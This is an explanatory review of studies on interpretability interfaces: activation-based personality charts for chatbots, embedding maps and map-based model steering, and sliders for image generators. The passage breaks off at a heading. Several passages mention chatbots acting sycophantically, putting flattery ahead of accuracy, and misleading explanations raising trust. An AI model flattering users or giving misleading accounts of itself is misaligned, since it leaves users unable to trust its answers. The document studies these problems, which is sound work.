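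People made their predictions before seeing any charts, so the predictions show how well they do unaided. They had some sense of what their prompts would do. For empathy, the correlation between prediction and score was 0.68. On average, however, they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious.

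There are several reasons to discount this result:

- The 15 traits are the ends of only eight scales. Expecting too much honesty and too little sycophancy could be one mistake that counts twice.
- People gave one rating from 0 to 10 for a whole scale, with 5 in the middle. After conversion, each point moved the prediction by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the predictions look more extreme than people intended.
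- Some of the scores were poor. When the researchers wrote prompts that asked for different levels of a trait, the requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five scales. For sycophancy and encouragement it explained only 56% to 57%, and for hallucination 34%. Four of the 11 misjudged traits (encouraging, factual, honest and sycophantic) belong to these three scales.

Someone who expected a factual chatbot may therefore have been right, and the score wrong.

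The chart made little difference to what people did:

| | Definitions only | Sunburst |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Got the personality they wanted (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. The two groups' final chatbots had similar personalities, and people with the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. Yet they rated the chart's helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.1.

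The chart could give a useful warning. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that the chatbot was not prioritising them, and later received false information. But people with the chart did not rewrite their prompts more often than people without it. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, since most reasonable prompts produce an acceptable supportive chatbot, and that people may need more than one session to learn to use the chart.

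They also conclude that the chart increased trust, but their data can't establish this. People in the sunburst group ended up trusting their chatbot more, but they had already trusted it slightly more before they saw the chart, although that initial difference was not significant. The change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

### Following a chatbot through a conversation

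A chart based only on the system prompt soon goes out of date, because each message can change how a chatbot behaves. In a 2026 study, Karny and colleagues tested a chart that updates after every message. They used a larger Llama model, six traits and 246 US adults.

Each participant completed two sessions. In each session, they read a chatbot's system prompt, rated how they expected the chatbot to behave, chatted with it for ten minutes, and rated it again. One chatbot was an ordinary assistant, and the other had instructions to be bold and to play any character the user proposed.

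Nobody saw a chart in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three displays:

- **Definitions only**, as in the first session.
- **A fixed sunburst** calculated from the system prompt.
- **An updating sunburst**, with a second chart of one trait's history and an alert for the trait that had just changed most.

The researchers measured each person's error across the six traits:

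error = √[ (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² ].

Both the ratings and the model's trait scores run from −1 to 1. Someone who is off by 0.6 on every trait has an error of 0.6, or six points on the form's scale from −10 to 10. Squaring the differences makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

In the first session, people's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot.

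In the second session, people with either sunburst chart made smaller errors than people with only definitions. When the ratings they gave after chatting were compared with the average score over the conversation, the groups' average errors differed by 0.36 standard deviations (d = −0.36). If the errors follow a bell curve, about 64% of people with a chart did better than the average person without one, compared with 50% if the charts had no effect. The charts helped mainly with the role-playing chatbot, whose behaviour was also harder to judge in the first session.

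The updating display beat the fixed one by a similar amount (d = −0.32, p = 0.037) when measured against the conversation's average score, but the difference was not significant against the first or last score. The average is a reasonable main measure for people who have just watched a whole conversation. But the researchers did not register their predictions in advance, which makes a p-value this close to 0.05 less convincing. They also tested the updating sunburst, the history chart and the alerts together, so we don't know which part helped.

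### Understanding the chatbot or reading the chart

The charts displayed the same trait scores that the researchers used to mark people's answers, so someone could do well by remembering the chart and ignoring the conversation. When people gave ratings before chatting, the chart was next to the form, so they didn't need to remember it. The charts had their largest effect on these ratings (d = −0.49), and Karny and colleagues describe that task as mainly a check that people understood the chart.

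A chart also shows people how to use the rating scale. Someone with only a list of definitions can't know how extreme the ends of each scale are. Two people might agree that a chatbot is fairly warm, but one might rate it 4 and the other 8. With a chart, they can see which number the researchers will count as right.

Karny and colleagues reply that people could not simply copy the answer, because they had to combine what they had seen over a whole conversation. If people had copied the last chart they saw, the updating display should have had a clear advantage when measured against the last score. It didn't, which supports their reply. But the form only asked people to "rate the activation level" of each trait, without mentioning the whole conversation. People could also have done this by remembering roughly where the wedges had been.

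A better reply is that, in validation, the scores closely followed the trait levels requested in system prompts. If the scores are accurate, people can learn about a chatbot by reading them, just as they can learn the temperature by reading a thermometer. But the validation did not cover how people perceive the chatbot's responses, so a chatbot with a low empathy score may still sound empathetic to the person using it.

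One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. This participant had the updating display but chose to judge from the text, described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. That gap of 1.38 alone makes the total error at least 0.56, even if the other five traits were rated perfectly.

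The researchers count this as a failure to use the information on the screen, although they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. They argue that activations can reveal things that don't show in the text, such as a decision to put flattering the user ahead of accuracy. That is possible, but the argument is less convincing for empathy, because a person looking for advice has good reason to care whether the advice is kind, whatever the activations look like.

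A plain answer to a factual question may also score as unempathetic even if no reader would call it cold, because the researchers created the unempathetic end of the scale with system prompts such as one telling the model to be detached and focus "only on facts". In two other conversations that the paper describes, the empathy score was also negative while people asked about retirement savings, and in one of them it dropped sharply when the participant changed the subject to personal finance.

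Still, the score sometimes matches a careful reader's judgment. The participant who changed the subject saw only the fixed sunburst, which showed mild empathy throughout. They found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The score, which they couldn't see, averaged −0.51 over the last nine turns.

A fairer test would have other people read the conversations and rate the chatbot's replies without seeing any scores. If the participants with charts also came closer to these ratings, the charts would have improved their understanding of the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers could also show some participants a chart from a different conversation. If those participants' ratings moved towards that chart's scores, they would be trusting the chart over what they had read.

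### Why more trust can be a problem

Trust helps people only if it is higher when a chatbot is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. At first, a user accepts 60% of its answers, right or wrong alike, and so accepts 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A reassuring display then raises the rate to 90%, so the user accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The user trusts the chatbot more but is no better at spotting its mistakes, and now believes six more of them.

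A better display might lead the user to accept 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. The user would accept the same 72 right answers but only 6 wrong ones. Both displays increase the number of answers the user accepts, so both could score well on a question about overall trust.

Karny and colleagues summarise several experiments in which explanations from language models increased people's trust. The increase depended less on whether an explanation was correct than on how it was presented, and even explanations that misrepresented the model's reasoning raised trust. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025), deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Other studies found that people's trust in a model's visible reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, not on the quality of the reasoning.

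Huang and colleagues similarly report that explanations can improve people's experience and understanding but often do little to reduce *over-reliance*, the tendency to accept a model's answers even when they are wrong. These experiments mostly tested explanations of a model's answers, not charts of its activations. But a chart can be just as misleading, because most people can't check where its numbers come from.

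Ten of the 19 participants in the TalkTuner study linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had inferred who they were. One said that when the inference was correct, "it made me trust the chatbot more". A correct guess about a user's age is a reason to expect more personal replies, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot's exercise plan is safe. TalkTuner also lowered trust, justifiably, among people who discovered that the chatbot gave worse answers to women.

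At the end of the 2026 sunburst study, people who saw only definitions rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher than at the start, on a seven-point scale, and their trust 0.27 points higher, although their judgements had not become more accurate. People who saw a sunburst chart showed no significant increase in either rating. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that the charts reduced overconfidence. Comparing the changes between groups directly would give stronger evidence, since one group can show a significant rise and another none even when the groups barely differ. If the result holds up, it would be more encouraging than the higher trust in the 2025 study, because people would know more about the chatbot without becoming more confident in it.

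A display's design can also encourage people to think before they trust a chatbot. Huang and colleagues point to *cognitive forcing functions*, such as making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which can reduce over-reliance. Explanations also work particularly well when people ask for them or when a model has just done something unexpected. The updating sunburst partly follows this idea by alerting people to sudden changes. The 2025 version had nothing comparable, and Karny and colleagues suggest that such prompts might have led people to think harder about what the chart implied for their chatbot.

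None of this helps if a chatbot's provider falsifies the display. In their ethics statement, Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its product look safer. Users of a closed chatbot could not check the chart against the model's activations, so they would need an independent auditor with access to the model to do it.

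## Can people correct a model by rearranging a map of its embeddings?

People can correct a model this way only if the software retrains the model on their changes. Many systems that let people rearrange a map just redraw it without changing the model. A few retrain the model, but the one with the most detailed published test also showed users the right answers, so it is hard to tell how much their rearranging contributed.

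Before moving a point, a person also has to decide that it is in the wrong place, which is difficult because much of what people see on a map comes from the method used to draw it.

### How a map is made

Suppose four photographs have embeddings that are all 1 unit apart. On a flat map, three of them can form a triangle with sides of length 1, but the fourth can't also be 1 unit from all three. At the centre of the triangle, it would be only 0.58 from each of the others. If the four form a square with sides of length 1, the diagonals are 1.41.

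The problem is much worse with real embeddings. CLIP's embeddings often have 512 numbers, and in 512 dimensions as many as 513 items can all be the same distance apart, compared with only three on a flat page. Every mapping method therefore has to distort some distances, and the methods differ in which ones they are designed to preserve.

**PCA** (principal component analysis) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. The map shows each item's position along these two directions and ignores all the others. If sticky notes account for little of the total variation, apples with and without notes may overlap on the map, even though CLIP's embeddings separate them.

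**Isomap** links each item to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two items along these links. It then places the items on a flat map so that the distances between them match the distances along the links as closely as possible, a step called multidimensional scaling (MDS). This works well if the items lie on something like a rolled-up sheet, which Isomap can flatten. Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2025) note in *Creating User-steerable Projections with Interactive Semantic Mapping* that such methods do poorly when the data have no such surface.

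**t-SNE** and **UMAP** are designed mainly to keep neighbours together. Both turn distances into similarities, then move the points until similar items are close on the map. They adjust the scale separately for each item, which strongly affects the result.

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, set out the calculation for UMAP. For each item i, the software finds the k nearest neighbours and gives each neighbour j the similarity

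exp(−(d_ij − d_i1) / σ_i),

where d_ij is the distance from i to j, d_i1 is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σ_i is a scale that makes the k similarities add up to log₂ k. Every other item gets a similarity of zero.

Suppose k = 4 and an item's neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The similarities must add up to 2, and they are about 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Another item's neighbours are at distances 10, 20, 30 and 40. Its scale is also ten times as large, so its similarities are exactly the same. After this step, the calculation no longer includes any information about which item's neighbours were closer.

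UMAP places points by repeatedly picking a pair of neighbours, pulling them together, and pushing one of them away from a few randomly chosen points. Damrich and Hamprecht worked out what this procedure optimises and found that the pushing is far weaker than UMAP's published formula implies. They also found that the layout depends almost entirely on which items are neighbours and very little on how similar those neighbours are. When they inverted the similarities between neighbouring cells from a worm, the map looked much the same.

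They also gave UMAP 1,000 points that were already two-dimensional, spread evenly over a ring. The ideal map would have been an exact copy. UMAP kept the circular shape but thinned the ring almost to a line.

### Which readings are unsafe

On a t-SNE or UMAP map, the gap between two clusters is a poor guide to how different they are. Apples may appear next to iPods and far from pears even if the model doesn't treat apples as more similar to iPods than to pears. Cluster size is also unreliable. Damrich and Hamprecht cite earlier work that found UMAP spreads out dense regions and contracts sparse ones, so the larger of two clusters on the map may be the more compact one in the original embeddings.

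The axes of these maps have no fixed meaning either, and even the clusters can be artefacts. Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) point out in *Emblaze* that the mapping method's settings and random starting positions can change the map dramatically. A person who draws the map several times can at least see which clusters appear each time.

PCA maps are easier to interpret. Ignoring dimensions never increases a distance, so if two items are far apart on an unscaled PCA map, they are at least that far apart in the full space. But two items that are close together on the map may differ greatly along a direction the map leaves out.

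Scientists often overlook these limits. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Of these, 46 compared clusters on a map, and 34 gave a meaning to the map's axes or regions. Either can be legitimate with the right method, but papers commonly interpreted distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve those distances. Some papers labelled the axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2" or treated the four quarters of a map as four groups. Others ran statistical tests on the map coordinates as if they were ordinary measurements.

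The review does not count how often each mistake occurred, so it shows that the mistakes are familiar but not how many conclusions are wrong. It also fairly criticises the use of PCA to find clusters, though the main danger is missing a group or merging two, because a clear gap on a PCA map is a real gap.

Many of the papers treated a map as a test. In one, researchers measured honey with an electronic sensor and took separate clusters on a PCA map as confirmation that the sensor could identify which flower the honey came from. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier for questions like this, since it can use all the dimensions. Similarly, a probe tested on new photographs will show better than a map whether a neural model's embeddings distinguish apples with notes from apples without them.

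### Maps for looking and probing

Some tools help people avoid these mistakes by showing more than the map. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes a widely known Google tool that can draw PCA and t-SNE maps. When a user clicks on an item, the tool lists its nearest neighbours with their distances. An engineer working on music recommendations could check that the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" and not a song from *Frozen*. The user can also search for two groups of items and use the difference between their averages as an axis. The same subtraction produces a trait vector, so this axis does have a meaning.

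Emblaze compares several sets of embeddings of the same items, such as those from two versions of a model. It animates the change from one map to the next and uses the full embeddings to highlight items whose neighbours have changed. After a correction, this could reveal side effects that nobody thought to test for.

Before building their tool, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine people who work with embeddings. All nine had used maps, but several doubted them, and two worried about false clusters. One said that t-SNE is useful mainly when a model has already learned what it should: "what it's showing you is interpretable, because you've already interpreted it before". When a model had gone wrong, the same person usually saw a mixture of everything and could not tell why, which suggests that maps may be of little help in finding faults.

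*From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) presents LAPEX, a tool that lets people see how a classifier handles images that would fall in the empty spaces between those plotted on a map. It uses a variational autoencoder, a second network that compresses each training image into a few numbers and can turn any such set of numbers back into an image. When a user picks an empty spot on the map, the software converts the position into an image and runs the classifier on it. A slider morphs one image into another, so the user can see where the classifier's answer changes.

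Sixteen computer scientists tried both LAPEX and a fixed t-SNE map on classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing. One task was to work out how an image would have to change for the classifier to put it in another class. They averaged 90% on this task with LAPEX and 63% with the t-SNE map. LAPEX's slider nearly shows the answer, so some improvement was to be expected. The researchers also warn that 16 people are too few to measure an effect of this size reliably.

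LAPEX also misled people. The researchers asked the 16 participants to rank three regions of the map by how much they would trust the classifier there. Nine ranked a region with no real images higher with LAPEX than with the fixed map, because LAPEX had filled it with generated images that the classifier labelled confidently. Four of the nine moved it above a region full of real images from a single class. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far each one is from real data.

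The t-SNE map's tidy clusters, by contrast, made some people more confident about where the boundary between two classes lay, although their answers were not significantly better. Neither map shows the classifier's actual boundaries. The LAPEX map doesn't show the classifier's representations either, because its positions come from the second network.

### What happens to a dragged point

None of these three tools changes the model or lets people tell the software that an item is in the wrong place. Research on *semantic interaction* started from the idea of letting people give that kind of feedback. An analyst moves a few items to show which ones belong together, and the software infers a rule that would explain the moves and applies it to the rest.

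In older systems, such as Dis-Function and Andromeda, the rule is a new way of measuring distance. Suppose each article has two features, topic and length, and the software computes

distance² = w₁(difference in topic)² + w₂(difference in length)².

Articles A and B are on the same topic but differ by 4 in length. A and C have the same length but differ by 3 in topic. With topic and length both weighted 0.5, the squared distance is 8 between A and B and 4.5 between A and C, so A appears closer to C on the map. The analyst drags B next to A. The software searches for weights that fit this move and finds, say, 0.9 for topic and 0.1 for length. The squared distances become 1.6 and 8.1, which puts A closer to B. Because the weights apply to every article, this one drag rearranges the whole map by topic.

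When a person moves points on the map, the software has to work backwards from the new positions to feature weights. *Leveraging deep contrastive learning for semantic interaction* explains that these systems therefore relied on very simple models, because t-SNE and UMAP are hard to run in reverse. The features also have to make sense to a person, as "topic" and "length" do. A single number in a 512-number embedding usually means nothing by itself.

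In DeepVA, Bian, Wenskovitch and North replaced hand-made features with the representations of a deep network. People and software reached agreement faster, especially on abstract tasks. But the network stayed the same, so the system could only reweight distinctions the network already made.

DeepSI removed that limit. Bian and North (2021), in *DeepSI*, fine-tune the network that produces the embeddings, using the analyst's moves as training examples. *NeuralSI (2024)* illustrates the steps with a collection of research articles about four risk factors for COVID-19:

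1. The software embeds all the articles with a pretrained network and draws a map.
2. The analyst moves a few articles to show which risk factor each one belongs with.
3. The software adjusts the network's weights so that distances between the new embeddings fit the analyst's layout.
4. It embeds all the articles again with the adjusted network and redraws the map.

An article the analyst never touched can now move because the network represents it differently. In the COVID-19 case study and in simulations on three text collections, the updated network captured the analyst's intention better than a fixed one did, after only a few moves by the analyst.

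*ImageSI* (Lin, Faust and North, 2024) extends the approach to pictures. In one example, an analyst wants to organise pictures of sharks and snakes by whether the animal's mouth is open. If the analyst drags an open-mouthed shark next to an open-mouthed snake, the software can't determine whether the move was about the mouths or the blue background. The analyst has to move enough varied examples to rule out the other possibilities. Feedback on explanations can be more specific, because a person marks the part of the picture that should not matter.

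### Retraining a classifier from the map

*SpaceEditing* (Wei, Xia and colleagues, 2022) lets users move points to improve a classifier, rather than to improve the map as in the systems described so far. It uses Isomap to draw a map of the 512 numbers in one of the last layers of ResNet18, a small image classifier. Each item appears as a thumbnail with a coloured dot for the predicted class. The user drags items one at a time or in groups, then presses a button to retrain the network.

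The software can't use the new screen position directly, because one position on the map could correspond to countless sets of 512 numbers. It looks at the neighbours instead. For each moved item m, it finds the k items with the same label that are closest to m's new position on the map. It then goes back to the 512-number versions of these items, p₁ to p_k, and combines them into a target:

P = Σ p_i / ‖m − p_i‖².

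Neighbours closer to m in the full space get more weight. As printed, the formula does not produce an average, because the weights don't necessarily add up to 1. Two neighbours both at distance 2 from m get weights of ¼ each, which puts P at half their average. Dividing by the sum of the weights would fix this.

In the same way, the software computes a point N from the k items with *different* labels that were closest to m before the move. The network then has to bring m closer to P than to N:

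distance loss = Σ max(‖m − P‖² − ‖m − N‖² + δ, 0).

The sum runs over all the moved items, and δ is a safety margin. Suppose that m's squared distance is 9 to P and 4 to N, with δ = 1. The loss is 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. If training changes the distances to 3 and 8, the expression inside the brackets is −4, so the loss is zero and the item needs no further adjustment. The software adds this loss to the usual penalty for wrong labels, with a weight for each:

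total loss = w_cls × label loss + w_dis × distance loss.

This is model steering, because retraining changes the network's weights.

Eight people tested it, on three small collections of images with four classes each:

- An archaeologist with seven years' experience spent up to 45 minutes on Chinese bronzes from different periods.
- A deep-learning researcher worked on photographs of household waste.
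- Six graduate students, all beginners in deep learning, worked on photographs of people facing up, down, left or right.

The archaeologist suspected that the network would confuse late Shang bronzes with early Western Zhou ones, and the map seemed to confirm this. He divided the centre of each class into subgroups by features such as shape, then moved the outlying bronzes to the subgroups where he thought they belonged. After retraining, the classes had clear boundaries on the map and lay in chronological order from left to right. This is a pleasing result, but four clusters placed in a row at random would be in chronological order, in one direction or the other, one time in 12.

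The researcher first moved only a few items, which changed little. He then moved the wrongly classified items next to correctly classified ones and moved the items in each class closer together, and accuracy rose over two more rounds. Wei and colleagues report that classification was better with editing than without it in all three tests.

### Whether the people made the difference

However, the software already had the correct labels. It put a pink box around every wrongly classified item. When the user pointed at one, a line and a circle showed roughly where the cluster for its correct class was. A person could follow these guides without knowing anything about bronzes or even looking at the thumbnails.

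Wei and colleagues compared the edited network with one retrained without any edits. The edited network therefore had two advantages, the person's moves and an additional loss that concentrated on the difficult items. That loss uses the labels to choose both P and N. The software could have moved each boxed item into the circle by itself and retrained the network in the same way. If that worked equally well, the gain would have come from the labels and the additional loss rather than from the archaeologist's 45 minutes of work.

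The labels also restrict what a person can express. If these are the labels in the dataset, an archaeologist who thinks the bronze is mislabelled can drag it into another period's cluster, but the software will still look for target items with the old label. He would do better to correct the label, because the label loss will otherwise keep penalising the network for assigning the bronze to the new period.

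His subgroups are the strongest counterargument. The labels give only the period, so when he grouped a bronze with others of the same shape, he added information that the software did not have. To test whether this helped, the researchers could have compared his moves with automatic ones, or hidden the guides. Users also saw the accuracy on screen before and after each update and chose when to stop, which tends to bias the reported results upward.

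An earlier version of the method produced tiny gains. In *Fine-tuning Deep Neural Networks by Interactively Refining the 2D Latent Space*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained a network on nine kinds of hand-drawn sketch and penalised it for differences between its map coordinates and the ones the user chose. Moving up to 30 sketches raised accuracy from 86.33% to 86.48% in one case and to 86.36% in another. On the 4,500 test sketches, 500 of each kind, that is about seven more correct answers in the first case and one in the second. In their *SpaceEditing* paper, the researchers describe the earlier method's effect as not significant.

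### Describing the groups in words

Two methods from a team led by Virginia Tech instead leave the network unchanged and use a language model to describe what the analyst's groups have in common.

Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, begin with an analyst who selects a few documents for each group. The language model writes a card for the group, with a name, a description, and rules for what belongs and what doesn't. It then reads every other document in the collection. If the document fits one of the groups, the model writes a short text explaining how, and otherwise it leaves the document alone. The software embeds this text and blends it with the document's own embedding:

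E′ = (1 − α)E_base + αE_aug.

E_base is the original embedding, E_aug is the embedding of the added text, and α sets the strength. The software then draws a new map from the blended embeddings.

In a demonstration on 120 Amazon reviews, the map separated clothing, electronics and health products when the analyst grouped reviews by product type, and it separated the same reviews by sentiment when the analyst grouped them as positive or negative. The cards also make a drag less ambiguous, because the analyst can read how the software has interpreted a group and correct any mistake.

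In a test on 112 research papers, a higher α separated the topics more. To check that the meaning of the added text mattered, the researchers replaced it with random passages of the same length from the same paper, and separation got worse. But separation was greatest at α = 1, where E′ comes entirely from the added text. That map reflects what the language model wrote about the papers, so it isn't evidence that the original embeddings distinguish the topics.

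Reading every document is slow and expensive. Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections*, reduced the work to a single request, in which the language model describes all the groups at once. The software embeds each description and combines it with the average embedding of the analyst's examples to make a *prototype* for group k:

p_k = normalize(γ p_seed + (1 − γ) p_profile).

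Here p_seed comes from the examples, p_profile comes from the description, γ is 0.5 by default, and "normalize" means rescaling the vector to length one. The software compares every item i with every prototype, using the cosine s_ik, and turns the result into a weight between 0 and 1:

w_ik = σ(20(s_ik − b_k)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The threshold b_k is halfway between the average cosine for the group's own examples and the average for the other groups' examples. If an item's highest weight is below 0.2, it stays where it is. Otherwise, the software moves its embedding z_i towards m_i, a weighted average of the prototypes that fit it best:

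z_i′ = normalize((1 − λ_i)z_i + λ_i m_i), where λ_i = 0.9 × the item's highest weight.

Suppose b_k is 0.45. An article with a cosine of 0.50 gets a weight of σ(1) = 0.73, so λ is 0.66 and the new embedding is about two-thirds prototype and one-third original. An article with a cosine of 0.35 gets a weight of σ(−2) = 0.12. If it fits no other group better, it doesn't move.

### A test with 5,000 articles

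The researchers compared the two methods on 5,000 articles about COVID-19, divided equally between case reports, diagnosis, prevention and treatment. Five examples from each category stood in for the analyst's groups. The table shows averages over three runs with different examples:

| | One request per article | One request in total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests to the language model | 5,001 | 1 |
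| Cost | $32.35 | $0.025 |
| Gain in separation | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| Gain in local coherence | 0.071 | 0.023 |
| Articles matched to the right category | 80% | 70% |

The separation score compares an article's average distance to others in its category (a) with its average distance to articles in the nearest other category (b). The score is 2(b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over all articles. An article scores 1, which the researchers consider ideal, when b is twice a. Before steering, the average was 0.435.

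The two methods are about equal on this measure, since the difference between them is smaller than the variation in the cheap method's gain between runs. The cheap method does worse on local coherence, the share of an article's ten nearest neighbours on the map that share its category. Local coherence rose from 78% to 80% with the cheap method and to 85% with the expensive one. The researchers explain that the cheap method pulls every article in a group towards the same prototype, while the expensive one writes a different text for each article.

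The last row of the table may matter more to a person reading the map. Both methods left about 11% of the articles alone. The method that needs less computation therefore moved about 18% of the articles, or roughly 900, mainly towards the wrong category. That is about twice as many as the other method. The paper's maps colour articles by their true category, so a reader can see these mistakes. An analyst with an unlabelled collection would see four neat clusters, with no sign that hundreds of articles were in the wrong one.

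The test also involved no analysts. The software drew the examples at random from the correct categories, so every group was accurate and the four groups together covered the whole collection. Real people choose unclear or untypical examples, and they may not know which categories exist. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Still, the cheaper method costs so much less that it is more practical for a first overview, and an analyst could spend some of the savings on having a language model read the doubtful articles individually.

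Oliveira and colleagues let the user type the categories instead of giving examples. A language model labels every item, for instance as an odd or even digit, and the software blends the label's embedding with the item's embedding before drawing the map. This suits people who already know how they want to divide the collection. It has the same weakness, because the map will separate odd digits from even ones whether or not the original embeddings did.

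### Which systems change the model

| System | What changes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding Projector, Emblaze, LAPEX | Nothing in the model | Looking or probing |
| Dis-Function, Andromeda, DeepVA | The weights in a distance formula | View steering |
| The two Virginia Tech methods, and typed categories | Copies of the embeddings | View steering |
| DeepSI, ImageSI | The network that produces the embeddings | Model steering, tested through the map |
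| SpaceEditing and its earlier version | The classifier | Model steering |

DeepSI is a borderline case. The analyst's moves change the embeddings that its network outputs, but if those embeddings are used only to draw the map, the analyst gets the same benefit as from view steering. The change matters elsewhere only if another program, such as a search engine, uses the adjusted network. Side effects then become a concern, because tuning the network to separate four risk factors may have made it worse at distinguishing other things.

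The Virginia Tech methods also worked on CLIP embeddings of 2,583 photographs of people doing various things. The steered map separated waving from brushing teeth much better, but CLIP itself stayed the same. A company could still change which photographs its searches return by putting the blended embeddings into its search index, but this would also carry the wrongly moved items into the results. The researchers did not test this use.

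If an analyst drags photographs of apples with "iPod" notes on them back among the other apples, and software retrains the classifier in response, she should compare the result with a classifier trained on the same photographs and correct labels without the dragging. Otherwise, she can't tell whether a map is a better way to correct a classifier than a list of its mistakes.

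## Can people steer image generators and recommenders with sliders and other controls?

People can steer an image generator with a few sliders if each one changes a single recognisable thing. They do much worse when every slider changes several things at once, and each extra slider slows them down. Most of the evidence comes from image generators that are now several years old. Recent papers describe controls that change what a recommender suggests, but that doesn't show that people would find the right control or like the results.

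Image generators are good for testing controls because the picture changes as soon as a person moves a slider. Researchers can also set a target picture and measure how close people get to it.

### How a slider changes a picture

Several of these experiments used StyleGAN2, a generator that produces pictures of one kind, such as faces. Its input is a vector z, often with 512 numbers, and its output is a picture G(z). The vector acts as the picture's embedding. Evirgen and Chen (2022), in *GANzilla*, give the formula for a slider:

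z₁ = z₀ + λd,

where z₀ produces the current picture, d is a direction and λ is the slider's position. If d leads towards an open mouth, raising λ gradually opens the mouth. Activation steering uses the same addition to change a language model's replies.

People can't work with 512 sliders, so tools often use PCA to pick out a few directions. But PCA doesn't label these directions or ensure that each one changes only one thing.

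Suppose a toy generator has a vector with two numbers, a and b, and draws a face with

smile = 2a + b and age = 40 − 5a + 5b.

A slider that raises a by 1 adds 2 to the smile but also makes the face look five years younger. A slider along (1, 1) adds 3 to the smile without changing the age, and one along (1, −2) takes 15 years off the age without changing the smile. These last two sliders control smile and age independently, but PCA could not have found both because they are not at right angles.

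In a real generator, the right direction may be hard to find because some properties usually appear together in the training pictures. *CausalSliders* distinguishes effects that belong together from those that don't. For example, making a person older should add wrinkles but not move the camera or change the background. *CompSlider* (2025) shows an earlier method's age slider putting a hat on a man. *VIBE* (2026), which presents an image editor, used sliders to make training examples and had to check each edit for unwanted changes. The person's gender had to stay the same and, unless the slider was for age, their apparent age could change by at most three years.

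### Why independent controls matter

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, measured how much such mixing hinders people. They showed people a starting picture and a target, and asked them to move the controls until the two matched. One version used simple shapes that varied in form, size, rotation and position. Fifteen online participants used three models, each with five unlabelled controls, and could skip a picture after 30 seconds of trying.

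People matched 75% of the targets with a model in which each control changed exactly one property, 51% with a model that partly separated the properties, and 15% with a model in which each control changed several. All three models had five controls, so the number of controls can't explain the difference. Picture quality can't explain it either, because the model people did worst with reproduced the shapes slightly more accurately than the one they did best with.

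People who understood the controls could set them one after another, while the others mostly nudged a control and checked whether the match percentage rose. One participant said nudging and checking took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. The SemanticLens user who moved sliders until the answer changed worked similarly.

Looking at examples was a poor substitute for using the controls. Other participants saw pictures made with high and low settings of a control, then guessed its setting in a new picture. When the pictures were simple curves, they guessed correctly 81% of the time for the model with mixed controls and 65% for the one with independent controls. The models ranked in the opposite order when people moved the controls themselves.

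### What each extra slider costs

Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022), in *GANSlider*, tested different numbers of controls with 138 people. Each person tried to recreate 14 faces in StyleGAN2, using between 1 and 10 sliders. Half the tasks had plain, unlabelled sliders, and the other half had sliders with a "filmstrip" of five previews showing the face at different slider positions. The software made each target face by setting the same sliders randomly, so a perfect match was always possible.

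Each extra slider increased the number of actions people took by about 19% and the time they needed by about 22.5 seconds. At that rate, using ten sliders would take over three minutes longer than using one. With more sliders, people also ended further from the target, gave up more often and found each slider harder to interpret.

The measured effects of adding sliders are approximate. Everyone started with one slider and worked up to ten, so they had more practice by the hardest tasks but may also have been more tired. The times also exclude tasks people gave up on, so they probably understate how much longer people take with many sliders.

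People using plain sliders usually tried each one in order from the top, and their first moves tended to take them further from the target. Previews helped people choose which slider to move and overshoot the right position less often. The number of actions stopped rising after about four sliders.

But people were not detectably faster or more accurate with previews. They needed time to look at the extra pictures, which also took 0.7 to 2.5 seconds to update. A faster system might save people time, but we can't tell from this experiment.

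Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once. This is sensible for unlabelled sliders found by PCA, but people may be able to handle more if the controls are easier to understand. Ross and colleagues tested this kind of control on models of handwritten digits. With a model that had a separate control for choosing the digit, people matched 73% of the targets using five controls and 71% using ten, although they found ten harder. With a model whose controls were all mixed, they matched 38% using five and 35% using ten.

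That second pair of figures makes the ten mixed controls look easier than they were, because the researchers kept only participants who matched at least one of seven targets. Those participants made up 42% of the people who tried the mixed controls, compared with 88% of those who tried the ten clearer ones.

### Helping people find the right control

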